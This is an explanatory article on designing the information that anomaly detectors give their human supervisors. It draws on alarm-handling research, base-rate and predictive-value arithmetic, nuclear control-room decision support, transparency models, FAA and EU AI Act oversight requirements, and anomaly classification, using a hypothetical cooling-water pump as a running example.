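# What anomaly-detection automation should show its human supervisors

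## What the detector does and what its supervisor must decide

Anomaly detection is the automated search for behaviour in a system, or in its data, that differs from what the system's operators expect. Power stations and factories use it to find failing equipment, banks to find fraud, and network administrators to find intruders. The detector is the automation that searches and raises alarms. The supervisor is the person who oversees the detector and the system it monitors, decides what to do about each alarm, and may overrule or replace the automation's action.

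Alarm systems usually take over only part of the job. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, place them on a four-stage scheme of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. Alarm systems cover the first stage and sometimes the second, and the human does the rest. Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025), in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems*, argue for handing the whole job to AI agents, but they acknowledge that in complex systems human experts still typically decide what intervention to make and when.

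### From measurements to an alarm

A detector needs a model of normal behavior, which engineers usually fit to past data from healthy operation. The detector compares each new stretch of data, called a window, with that model and computes an anomaly score, which measures how far the window is from normal. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, sort the current methods for time-ordered measurements into six families. Forecasting is the easiest to follow. The model predicts the next *p* values from the recent past, and the score is the average squared gap between prediction and measurement:

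score = (1/*p*) × sum of (measured value − predicted value)²

A reconstruction detector instead compresses the window into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. Because the model is fitted to normal data, it should rebuild abnormal data badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score. Other families use the distance from past examples or the improbability of the data under a statistical distribution, and the newest convert the measurements into text and prompt a large language model for a judgement. A score of 7.3 from one method has no fixed relation to a score of 7.3 from another.

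Someone also has to choose the threshold, and practice varies. Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, use the 95th percentile of the scores on the training data as their default. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a study of industrial control systems, uses the 99.5th percentile on normal data. If healthy operation continues to look as it did in those data, the first rule flags about 5% of healthy windows and the second about 0.5%. Engineers who have labelled anomalies can tune the threshold directly. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026), on the SAFARI-1 research reactor, picks the value that gives the best F1, a measure combining the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are right. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (2026) tests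 a wide range of thresholds, counts the false alarms at each, and sets the threshold for its score at 0.9973.

The score and the threshold can fail separately. *Where Does Detection Fail?* points out that a score may rank real attacks well above normal traffic while a threshold carried over from earlier data produces far too many false alarms. Zhong and colleagues note that fixed thresholds degrade when operating conditions shift, because the scores shift too. An alarm may therefore mean only that the plant has entered a mode that the model of normal behavior does not cover. According to *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026), a single threshold on the largest deviation across all sensors often misses gradual trouble at one of them, so the paper sets a threshold for each sensor.

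### One line about a pump

In a hypothetical plant, a detector monitors the sensors of the cooling-water system. When the flow through one pump begins to fall, the supervisor's screen shows only the pump's name and "anomaly, score 7.3".

The supervisor must now understand the anomaly, check whether the automation is right, and intervene if necessary. In practice these tasks overlap. In *Alarm initiated activities*, Stanton (1994) modelled alarm handling, drawing on what control-desk engineers report doing. They notice the alarm, accept it (which usually silences the sound) and quickly analyse it. They then ignore it, monitor the situation, try a superficial fix or investigate the cause. Some try the superficial fix to see what happens, even when they suspect that the alarm needs investigation. After any correction, they monitor the plant to see whether it worked.

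Stanton's example is an overheated pump that feeds a tank. The pump may have a physical fault, the storage vessel may be empty, the supply pipe may be blocked or leaking, or the valve may be closed. If the valve is closed, opening it solves the problem. Stopping the pump would also protect it, but then the product needs another route to the tank. The alarm indicates only that a threshold has been crossed, so it gives the operator no basis for choosing between these options. The operator can work through all four causes only if all four come to mind.

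The line about the cooling-water pump is poorer still, because it does not even name the quantity that is out of range. From "anomaly, score 7.3" the supervisor cannot tell:

- whether the flow triggered the alarm, or the motor current, or a change in how the two move together;
- whether the pump is failing or only its flow sensor;
- how much flow the pump has lost, and whether the loss is sudden or has been building for days;
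- what the loss would do to the equipment that needs the cooling;
- how long the plant has before damage or an automatic shutdown;
- whether 7.3 lies just above the threshold or far beyond it, and how often alarms like this one have turned out to be real;
- which measurements to look at in order to confirm or dismiss the alarm;
- whether the detector is receiving valid data, and whether its model of normal covers the way the plant is running today;
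- whether some automatic system has already responded, and what the supervisor could still do.

An experienced supervisor will fill in some of this from memory. Someone who knows that the pump is in maintenance, for example, will not be surprised by the alarm. But relying on memory can also mislead, and Stanton warns that operators may wrongly infer the nature of an alarm and then act on the mistake.

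### How often an alarm is right

For any window there are four possible outcomes. The detector may sound for a real fault (a hit), stay silent during one (a miss), sound without one (a false alarm), or stay silent when all is well (a correct rejection). Engineers usually describe a detector by two rates:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

false-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

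Both rates start from the true state of the plant, which the supervisor does not know. The supervisor knows only whether the alarm has sounded, and needs the probabilities that run the other way. These are the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, and the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are correct:

PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms)

NPV = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses)

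Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) argue in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that operators can estimate these two values more or less accurately from experience, but not the technical rates behind them.

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 windows, 10 of which contain a real fault. It catches 9 of the 10 and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 9,990.

| | Real fault | No fault | Total |
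|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Silence | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 9/109, or about 8%. The NPV is 9,890/9,891, or about 99.99%. The detector is technically good, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, but about eleven out of twelve of its alarms are false.

The cause is the base rate, the share of windows that contain a fault at all. If *p* is the base rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

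PPV = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

When *p* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so raising the hit rate barely improves the PPV. Catching all 10 faults would lift it only to 9%. To make an alarm as likely true as false, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%. Ten faults is also a high estimate, because 10,000 one-minute windows cover just under a week, and few plants have ten faults a week. With only one fault, the PPV falls below 1%.

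Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from real intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be true. He noted a possible objection that his figures treat an attack as one brief event, whereas some anomaly detectors look for a lasting change, such as a stranger using a stolen account. Similarly, the PPV for the pump depends partly on what one counts as an alarm, because a real loss of flow lasts for many windows, and a hundred false windows may amount to a few long false alarms.

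Newer detectors can still raise mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Wen and Chen inserted artificial anomalies into about 1% of the points in building-energy data. Two conventional forecasting models caught roughly a third of them, and only about 7% of the flagged points were true anomalies. Those models are weak detectors, but *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tests a much stronger one that combines several methods for spotting AI-generated images. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.9985 on familiar data. If 1% of images were synthetic, about 13% of its alerts would be correct.

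Headline measures of quality tend to hide this. The AUC does not change with the base rate, but the PPV (called precision in machine-learning papers) does, a contrast that *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces through earlier work. Plain accuracy is worse, because a model can be 99% accurate without finding a single true case, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes. In the example above, a detector that never sounded would be right in 99.9% of windows, against 99.0% for the one that catches nine faults. Some benchmark scores for time-series detectors are also lenient. One common method counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags a single moment of it, and Zhong and colleagues report that random scores can look competitive under that rule. *DQE* (2026) finds that most metrics score one long false alarm the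 same as several scattered ones of equal total length, although the scattered ones would trigger more needless interventions. A supervisor should therefore want the PPV at the plant's own base rate, which a benchmark score does not supply.

The alarm is still informative. The chance of a fault in a given window is 0.1% before it sounds and 8% afterwards, about eighty times higher. Silence is much less informative, because it raises the chance that there is no fault only from 99.9% to 99.99%, and a detector that has stopped working is also silent.

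### Compliance and reliance

A supervisor can depend on a detector by acting when the alarm sounds, which is called compliance, or by not acting while it is silent, which is called reliance and leaves them free for other work. Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). On his account, compliance should depend mainly on the positive predictive value (PPV), and reliance on the negative predictive value (NPV).

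If the supervisor can't check an alarm against other data, the rational rule is to act when the PPV times the harm that action would prevent exceeds (1 − PPV) times the harm of acting needlessly. At a PPV of 8%, acting is justified if the harm prevented is more than about eleven times the harm of a needless response. For the pump, this could easily justify starting a standby unit but perhaps not shutting down the plant. The rule also implies that, for a given pair of harms, the supervisor should respond to every alarm or to none. People seldom do this. In experiments by Bliss and colleagues that Manzey and colleagues review, most participants responded to a share of alarms that roughly matched the PPV, and only about 10% responded to all or none. In another of the reviewed studies, most responses were quick at PPVs of 0.39 and above but slow at 0.25. This is the "cry-wolf" effect, and Manzey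 and colleagues observe that PPVs below 0.5 are much more common in the field than higher ones.

The link between predictive values and behaviour has reasonable support. *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (2022), a meta-analysis of only eight records, found that people who could not see the underlying data complied more as the PPV rose and relied more as the NPV rose. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (2026), Jackson, Sato and colleagues had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-warning aid. Participants complied more with an aid prone to misses and relied more on one prone to false alarms.

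Compliance and reliance may not be independent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students a joystick tracking task and a gauge to monitor for failures. For one group, the alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded falsely in 32 of the 40 trials without one. Its PPV was 56%, and its NPV was 100% because it was never silent during a failure. If reliance depended on the NPV alone, these students should have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent, as the group with a perfect alarm could. But they tracked significantly worse than that group even during silence, which Dixon and colleagues take as a sign that they were still paying attention to the gauge. The study was small, and half of its trials contained a failure, which is far from plant conditions. Its result is compatible with Jackson's, because Jackson compared two faulty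 aids with each other, while Dixon and colleagues compared a faulty aid with a perfect one.

If the effect carries over to real control rooms, false alarms waste more than the time spent answering them. A supervisor who has dismissed a hundred false alarms from the cooling-water detector may also start watching the pump's flow gauge when no alarm is sounding, even though there is almost never a fault at those times, and leave other work undone.

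## Working out what information the supervisor needs

The nine questions about the pump came from thinking through a single alarm. A designer who works this way may miss some questions, and may fill the screen with whatever the detector computes. It is more systematic to start from the decisions the supervisor must make and work back to the information each one needs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews control-room displays for safety, and its *Advanced Information Systems Design* (2000) treats this analysis as a vital step in designing them. It also warns that displays that appeal to engineers may not suit the people who run the plant, and that a badly designed display can lead operators to take wrong actions or omit necessary ones.

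### From likely errors to information

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) applies this approach to nuclear control rooms. When a disturbance begins, the operators may have to choose an abnormal operating procedure (AOP), a set of written steps for one kind of disturbance. A large reactor has many of these procedures, and a wrong or late choice can let the disturbance grow into an emergency. AI models can already classify known disturbances accurately, but most output a single diagnosis. Cho and Lee ask what else the operators need to judge that diagnosis.

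They begin with ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), an NRC method for analysing operator error. ATHEANA divides the operators' work during a disturbance into four activities. For each one, Cho and Lee name the likely errors and the information that could prevent them. (A "trip" is an automatic shutdown.)

| Activity | Likely errors | Information that could prevent them |
|---|---|---|
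| Monitoring and detection | Missing a critical alarm among many; misjudging readings from a faulty sensor | Whether the plant meets the conditions for entering a procedure; results of sensor checks |
| Situation assessment | Confusing the cause of the disturbance | The diagnosis and the reasons for it |
| Response planning | Responding late after misjudging the time available | Time left before a trip; predicted course of the key variables |
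| Response implementation | Omitting a step, operating the wrong control, acting late | Support for carrying out the procedure and restoring lost functions |

The supervisor could make any of these errors with the cooling-water pump. They might miss its alarm among thirty others, mistake a dead flow sensor for a failing pump, blame the pump when someone has closed a valve, or assume that several hours remain when there is only one.

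The method depends on the analyst foreseeing errors, because the screen won't include information to prevent an error that is missing from the table. This table has no entry for an operator who dismisses a true alarm because the last ten were false. With a PPV of 8%, that may be the most likely error, and preventing it requires showing the operator how often such alarms are right.

The table also gives no order. For that, Cho and Lee use the decision ladder, which Jens Rasmussen proposed to describe how operators get from observations to actions under time pressure. The ladder alternates between what the operator does and what the operator knows as a result. In simplified form, it would run like this for the pump:

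1. The alarm alerts the supervisor.
2. The supervisor looks at the flow, the motor current and the outlet pressure, and now has a set of observations.
3. From these, the supervisor identifies the state of the pump, or at least a few candidates, such as a blocked intake, a partly closed valve or a faulty flow sensor.
4. The supervisor predicts what each candidate would lead to and decides which one to act on.
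5. The supervisor chooses a response, such as starting the standby pump, and carries it out.

Cho and Lee argue that a diagnostic system must support the middle of the ladder, where operators identify the state, generate candidates and evaluate them. An alert that reads "Anomaly, score 7.3" supports only the first step. A bare diagnosis of "blocked intake" gives the supervisor the result of step 3 without the observations behind it or the alternatives to it.

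Operators do not always go through the steps in order, as the superficial fixes in Stanton's study show. A display should therefore let the supervisor see the time left and the available actions without first working through the diagnosis.

By combining the ladder with the first two ATHEANA activities, Cho and Lee arrive at seven categories of information:

- **Alert:** something abnormal has happened.
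- **Diagnostic result:** the most likely abnormal state, with the number of its procedure.
- **Diagnostic candidates:** other possible states, with a confidence level for each.
- **Diagnostic reasons:** the plant systems and variables that contributed most to the diagnosis.
- **Trip margin time:** how long the plant has before it shuts down automatically.
- **Entry conditions:** whether the plant meets the formal conditions for starting the procedure, with current values and setpoints.
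- **Signal validation:** whether a faulty instrument may be producing the symptoms.

The list does not cover all the information a supervisor needs to intervene, because a separate module chooses and carries out the response.

The list also omits some information about the AI itself. Cho and Lee name three obstacles to using AI diagnosis in real plants: the models may behave unpredictably in situations outside their training data, they are sensitive to instrument faults, and they can perform worse because simulated training data differ from real plant data. Signal validation addresses the instrument faults, but nothing in the seven categories would show operators that the plant has entered a state outside the model's training data. The confidence level might fall in such a state, but not necessarily.

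### What to show always and what to show on request

If the screen showed all seven categories in full, operators would have a lot to read during a disturbance. Cho and Lee therefore permanently display only the state of the plant, the alarms, the top diagnosis, and whether the entry conditions hold. Operators can call up the other candidates with their confidence levels, the trends of relevant variables, the contributions to the diagnosis, the details of signal validation, and the trip margin.

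The screen they built departs from this plan in places. The trip margin has its own colour-coded panel, although the plan makes it available only on request. The screen's approach seems better, because an operator who wrongly believes there is plenty of time has no reason to ask how much is left. Signal validation items appear automatically when the system finds a fault and otherwise stay hidden.

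The treatment of candidates is harder to defend. Cho and Lee criticise existing systems for giving a single result, and they offer candidates so that operators can compare explanations. But their screen opens with one procedure number and one name on a yellow panel, and the alternatives and confidence levels appear only when the operator selects that panel. An operator in a hurry may never select it, and would then see only a single result, as in the systems Cho and Lee criticise.

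Cho and Lee give a reasoned method for deciding what a display should contain, but they have not tested their interface with operators. They claim that putting everything on one screen reduces cognitive load and supports faster and more accurate judgement, and they leave measuring these effects to future work with a plant simulator.

In a note to the 2003 edition of its human factors standard, the US Federal Aviation Administration suggests that user requirements can determine whether data are always available, available at the user's discretion, or left out because the user does not need them. Much of what a detector computes, including most of its intermediate results, belongs in the last group.

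Designers can sort the rest by asking whether the supervisor would know to look for it. Information that could change the decision to investigate must be visible from the start, because the supervisor may dismiss the alarm without opening the details. This includes how likely the alarm is to be real, how long the plant has to respond, and whether the detector is working. The plots and detailed reasons can wait, since they are useful only to someone who has decided to investigate.

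### Two meanings of transparency

Whereas Cho and Lee start from the operator's tasks, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model starts from the automation and sets out what a person should know about it. Situation awareness means, roughly, knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Chen, Procci and colleagues introduced the model at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Their definition of transparency, quoted in slides on the US National Academies website, is how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning.

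A later summary by Chen, Barnes and colleagues gives the three levels:

- **Level 1** is what the agent is currently doing and planning.
- **Level 2** is the reasoning behind it.
- **Level 3** is what the agent projects will happen.

For the cooling-water detector, Level 1 might read "monitoring pump flow; alarm raised at 14:10". Level 2 would add that the flow is well below the value the detector predicted for the current pump speed. Level 3 would add that the flow will reach the shutdown limit in about an hour if it keeps falling at the same rate.

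Level 3 is the most useful addition, because a score describes only the present and the past. SAT suits detectors less well in other ways. The Army developed it for agents that act, such as a small robot supporting an infantry squad, and the operator of such a robot needs to know its plans. A detector that only raises alarms has few plans to show. SAT is also mainly about the agent, so a designer could provide all three levels of information about the detector and still leave out the standby pump.

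The model is also imprecise about what belongs at each level. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US nuclear industry, found that designers who used SAT put the same kind of content at different levels, or repeated it at several, sometimes within one interface. They also dispute the claim by Chen, Barnes and colleagues that operators consistently perform better with more transparent agents.

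Their more basic objection is that the word "transparent" has two opposite meanings. In human factors research, transparent automation is automation whose goals, workings and performance the operator can see, which Skraaning and colleagues call "seeing-into" transparency. In remote operation and computer networking, a transparent system is one that the user does not notice at all, which they call "seeing-through" transparency. An engineer told to make a detector transparent could therefore expose its reasoning or hide it completely, and would be following an established usage either way. Skraaning and colleagues propose reviving an older term, "apparency", for the "seeing-into" sense.

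They use the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can go wrong when designers choose the second. Its flight-control function MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing assumed that MCAS would work reliably in the background, and left it out of the flight crew manual and the pilots' transition training. On two flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and both aircraft crashed after the pilots fought a system without being able to see that it was active or what it was for.

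Skraaning and colleagues accept that some automation can stay invisible. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, corrects skids without the driver having to understand it, and they see little reason to change that. They also expect that a radical "seeing-into" design for advanced automation would almost certainly overload operators with information.

The two cases differ in whether a person will ever have to take over. Boeing wrongly assumed that no pilot would need to intervene in MCAS. Nobody could assume that about an anomaly detector, because every alarm hands the problem to a human. The supervisor therefore needs to see into the detector at least when an alarm sounds.

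The supervisor does not need to understand the algorithm fully. For opaque systems such as deep neural networks, Skraaning and colleagues describe a middle course they call attainable comprehension, in which operators are given the means to form a simplified rationale for an output, good enough to justify acting on it. For the pump, "flow is 12% below the expected value for this speed" would be enough, even if the supervisor does not know how the model calculated the expected value.

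### What the FAA and the EU require

Regulators have approached the same question through minimum requirements. The FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016) applies to the systems that the agency buys or builds, mainly for air traffic control. It says that an automated system should:

- keep the user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output;
- inform the user if it fails or degrades;
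- inform the user who selects a potentially unsafe mode;
- not interfere with manual work;
- allow manual override.

The first requirement resembles SAT's Level 1. The second's only counterpart in Cho and Lee's seven categories is the check for faulty instruments. The FAA repeats the second requirement in stronger terms elsewhere in the standard, where it writes that automation failures "shall" be unambiguously obvious to the user.

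Under another rule, automation that runs for long periods without incident should give some indication that it is still monitoring. If supervisors are shown faults only when the system finds them, as in Cho and Lee's signal validation, a blank panel could mean either that there is no fault or that the checking software has stopped. A small sign that changes with each new batch of data would let the supervisor tell which.

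The FAA also wants users to be able to check the automation's setup and input data, because a failure may come from bad inputs as well as from the algorithm. Its rule on false alarms is headed "Inform users of the probability of a true alarm", but the rule itself is only that users should know that false alarms are inevitable, particularly when the event is rare. A training course could satisfy that rule without giving the supervisor a PPV.

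*Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) proposes a revised automation chapter, under which the system should make clear whether the user or the computer is supposed to perform a particular task at a given time. For the pump, the supervisor needs to know whether the standby unit will start by itself.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act describes what the human overseer must be able to do, and leaves it to the system's provider to make that possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk AI systems must allow human oversight while they operate, in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context of use. According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations,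 monitor its operation, remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output, and interpret that output correctly. They must also be able to decide against using the system, disregard or reverse its output, and intervene or stop it safely.

Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" in the AI system itself, not in the plant it monitors. A detector could provide excellent information about the pump and still fall short of the article if its supervisor could not tell when the detector was malfunctioning.

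Article 14 does not require the screen to show any particular item, so a provider could try to meet some of it with manuals and warnings. These may not be enough to address over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the problem. A supervisor who knows about automation bias still needs evidence about the specific alarm.

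The requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the first high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for the others. Whether they will cover a given detector depends on its use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A detector that protects a power station's cooling system could qualify, but one that only helps schedule maintenance probably would not.

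### The anomaly record

An anomaly record is everything the detector reports about one anomaly, field by field. Cho and Lee's method supplies much of the record for the pump, including the possible causes, the reasons and the time margin. The FAA's rules add the detector's health and the means of override, and the proposed revision adds what the automation will do by itself. Because of the base-rate problem, the record must also state how often such alarms are real.

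Severity, impact and priority need their own fields. Cho and Lee can omit them, perhaps because each of their diagnoses leads to a written procedure. A general-purpose detector has no such procedures, and its supervisor may face several alarms at once.

The figures in the filled-in record below are invented but consistent with each other. The flow has fallen 12% in 90 minutes, and the plant shuts down automatically at 20% below the expected flow. At the same rate, it will fall the remaining 8% in another 60 minutes. The confidence entry uses the PPV of about 8% from the earlier example.

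The second-to-last column is based on whether the supervisor would know to ask for the information. The possible causes are always visible, unlike in Cho and Lee's design, so that the supervisor does not settle on the first one. Severity and impact are available on request because the priority already shows which alarm to take first. The anomaly score, once the only information shown, is now a detail for someone checking the detector. Operators have not tested this split between permanent and on-request information either, and a plant with many simultaneous alarms might need to show less permanently.

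| Field | Question it answers | Task | When shown | Entry for the pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and quantity | What is abnormal? | Understand | Always | Cooling-water pump, flow |
| Type | What kind of departure is it? | Understand | Always | Gradual fall |
| Size and duration | How large is it, and how long has it lasted? | Understand | Always | 12% below expected flow, after falling for 90 minutes |
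| Possible causes | What could explain it? | Understand | Always | Blocked intake, partly closed valve, worn pump or faulty flow sensor |
| Severity | How bad is the condition in itself? | Understand | On request | Moderate: the pump is running with reduced flow |
| Impact | What would it do if it is real? | Understand | On request | Equipment loses cooling; the plant shuts down |
| Priority | Which alarm should come first? | Intervene | Always | High |
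| Confidence | How likely is the alarm to be real? | Check | Always | About 1 in 12 such alarms has been real |
| Evidence | Which data could confirm or refute it? | Check | On request | Plots of flow, motor current and outlet pressure |
| Explanation | Why did the detector raise the alarm? | Understand and check | On request | Measured flow is well below the prediction for this pump speed |
| Anomaly score | How far is the data from the model of normal? | Check | On request | 7.3, against a threshold of 5.0 |
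| Detector health | Is the detector working, and does its model fit today's conditions? | Check | Always | Running on live data; model covers the current operating mode |
| Time margin | How long does the supervisor have? | Intervene | Always | About 60 minutes until automatic shutdown |
| Automatic response | What has the automation done, and what will it do? | Intervene | Always | Nothing so far; the standby pump will not start by itself |
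| Options | What can the supervisor do? | Intervene | On request | Start the standby pump, reduce the cooling load, or keep monitoring |

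## Saying what kind of anomaly it is

The pump's record lists the anomaly's type as "gradual fall". That describes the shape of the data, which the supervisor could see from a plot. The supervisor can't tell from it whether the pump is failing, the flow meter is drifting or someone has changed how the plant runs, and each calls for a different response.

### Statistical form and operational kind

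The word "type" can refer to the pattern in the data or to what has happened in the plant. The pattern is the anomaly's statistical form. Four forms are common:

- A **point anomaly** is a single reading far from the rest. The flow drops to zero for one second and then returns.
- A **contextual anomaly** is a reading that would be normal in other circumstances. A flow of 60% is normal when the pump runs slowly at night, but not when it runs at full speed.
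- A **collective anomaly** is a series of readings that are normal one by one but not together. The flow reading stays at exactly the same value for an hour, although real flow always fluctuates a little.
- A **lasting shift** is a move to a new level, or a steady drift towards one. The pump's 12% fall over 90 minutes is a drift.

What has happened in the plant is the anomaly's operational kind, and the supervisor's response depends mostly on this:

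| Operational kind | Example at the pump | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Process fault | Debris blocks the intake | Restore the cooling, for example with the standby pump |
| Faulty sensor | The flow meter drifts and reads too low | Use other instruments and have the meter repaired |
| Bad data | The network drops readings and the software fills in zeros | Have the data link repaired |
| Unusual but harmless operation | A valve closes partway because the plant needs less cooling | None, apart from recording the case |
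| Deliberate attack | An intruder alters the readings or closes a valve | Isolate the control network and run the pump by hand |

An anomaly's form only hints at its kind. A slow drift may come from a clogging intake or an ageing flow meter. A frozen reading may come from a dead sensor, or from an intruder who replays old data to hide what the pump is doing.

An anomaly score can detect a problem without identifying it, as a small experiment with reactor data illustrates. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system of cooperating AI agents for engineering and plant operation. They trained a model on normal operating data for a small nuclear reactor, then added artificial disturbances to the temperature sensors, the heat removal and the power. They scored each window of data by its distance from the nearest normal examples. The score rose during every disturbance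 and fell back afterwards, so the method worked as a detector. But it rose for a bad thermometer and for a cooling problem alike, so a supervisor who saw only the score could not have told which had occurred. Grosvenor and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, not a result fit for deployment.

### Getting from the form to the kind

The simplest way to identify the kind of anomaly is to write rules based on what engineers know about the plant. For example, water in a large pipe cannot stop and start again within a second, so a flow reading that drops to zero for one second must come from the sensor or the data link. GURU's rules use records of each value's units and physical limits, so the software can catch a reading that is out of range or in the wrong unit. Rules are easy to inspect, but they cover only the situations that someone foresaw.

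Comparing redundant sensors is the most direct way to tell a faulty sensor from a faulty process. If two flow meters disagree, at least one is wrong, and a third will usually show which. In a plant with only one flow meter, software can estimate the flow from the motor current and the pressure, then compare it with the meter's reading. The signal validation that Cho and Lee want on the operator's screen could work this way. Such comparisons fail when the sensors share a weakness, such as a common power supply or a network that an intruder controls.

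A classifier learns the kinds of anomaly from labelled examples. It can recognize combinations of symptoms that nobody has written a rule for, but it needs examples of every kind. Real faults are rare, so engineers often train it on simulated faults, which may differ from real ones.

The system can also search its records for similar past cases and suggest the causes people found for them. One good example may be enough for this, but the suggestion will be wrong if the new fault resembles an old one with a different cause.

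### Candidates and "unknown"

Any of these methods can produce a single label, but showing only the most probable kind of anomaly is dangerous when most alarms are false. Suppose that of every twelve past alarms like the pump's, six came from a faulty flow meter, four from harmless changes in operation and one from a real fault in the pump or its intake, while one was never explained. This matches the record's figure of 1 real alarm in 12. Without further evidence, the most probable label is always "faulty flow meter", which would be right half the time but would hide every real fault.

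With a list of candidates, the supervisor can choose a response that suits several of them. For example, starting the standby pump is right if the main pump is failing, and does little harm if only the meter is faulty. A list also shows what needs checking. In Cho and Lee's design, when an operator selects a different candidate, the rest of the screen changes to show the reasons and entry conditions for that candidate, so the operator can test each one in turn.

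A long list of candidate anomaly types takes time to read, and the supervisor may still settle on the first entry. The confidence attached to each candidate is useful only if it is calibrated, so that candidates given 60% are right about 60% of the time.

Even a well-ordered list can mislead if the true cause is not among the kinds the classifier knows. Many classifiers compute a score *z* for each known kind and convert the scores into confidences with a formula called the softmax:

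confidence in kind *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / sum of exp(*z*) over all known kinds

The confidences for the known faults always add up to 100%, even when the fault is new. Scores of 1, −2 and −3 give confidences of about 94%, 5% and 2%. Scores of −9, −12 and −13 give the same confidences, because only the differences between the scores matter. A window that matches none of the known faults can therefore still be labelled as one of them with high confidence.

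The type field needs an "unknown" entry for anomalies that fit no known kind. A test separate from the classifier can measure how far the window lies from the known examples of every kind, and show "unknown" if it is too far from all of them. Training the classifier on a class of miscellaneous faults is not enough, because a new fault may resemble none of them. GURU's design similarly checks for unfamiliar data before each learned component and estimates uncertainty after it. If either check fails, control passes to a validated fallback; when a detector only gives advice, the supervisor fills that role.

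Engineers must choose the threshold for "unknown" carefully, because one that is too low will label most alarms "unknown" and make the field useless, while one that is too high will give new faults the names of known ones. The display should also make clear that "unknown" does not mean "harmless", since a fault that nobody has seen before may deserve more attention than a familiar one.

### AURA's dialogue with the operator

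AURA is a system for underwater robots that combines candidates, past cases and the operator's own knowledge. Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics*, built it for a vehicle that a pilot steers through a cable. A simulation of the vehicle, called a digital twin, receives the same commands as the real one and supplies a model of its normal behaviour. AURA raises an alarm when the vehicle departs too far from that model, measured by the squared Mahalanobis distance:

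MD² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the vehicle's current state, *μ* is the normal average, and Σ describes how the measurements normally vary together. The same deviation counts for more in a measurement that usually varies little.

One language model then describes the anomaly in words. A larger one searches manuals and engineering forums, ranks the possible causes and shows the operator the most probable one with the evidence for it. The operator can challenge this diagnosis or add facts that the sensors cannot supply. Once the operator confirms a diagnosis, AURA stores the case for future use.

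Buchholz and colleagues illustrate this with a compass. When the problem first occurs, the system can report only the form of the anomaly, which is that the heading is 35 degrees when it should be 2. If the operator traces this to magnetic interference, the system will identify the next similar deviation as that kind of anomaly and suggest a nearby metal structure or poor calibration as possible causes.

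Researchers tested AURA on a real vehicle in a water tank by pushing it or obstructing its movement. They compared the system with an empty memory to the system with five stored cases, repeating the comparison five times for each of three classes of disturbance. An expert rated how specific each description was, from 1 to 5. With the stored cases, the average rating rose from 2.7 to 4.8, and the number of dialogue turns needed to agree on a diagnosis fell from 6.2 to 1.8.

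This is encouraging but weak evidence. There was one rater, and the scale's definition of a 3 mentions the use of past cases, which favours the system that has them. The dialogue ended when the operator and the system agreed and the operator was more than 90% confident, so fewer turns mean faster agreement but not necessarily more correct diagnoses. All the disturbances were physical, so the experiment did not test whether AURA can distinguish a faulty sensor from a real problem. The two measures also do not show how often AURA wrongly attributed a new fault to a stored cause.

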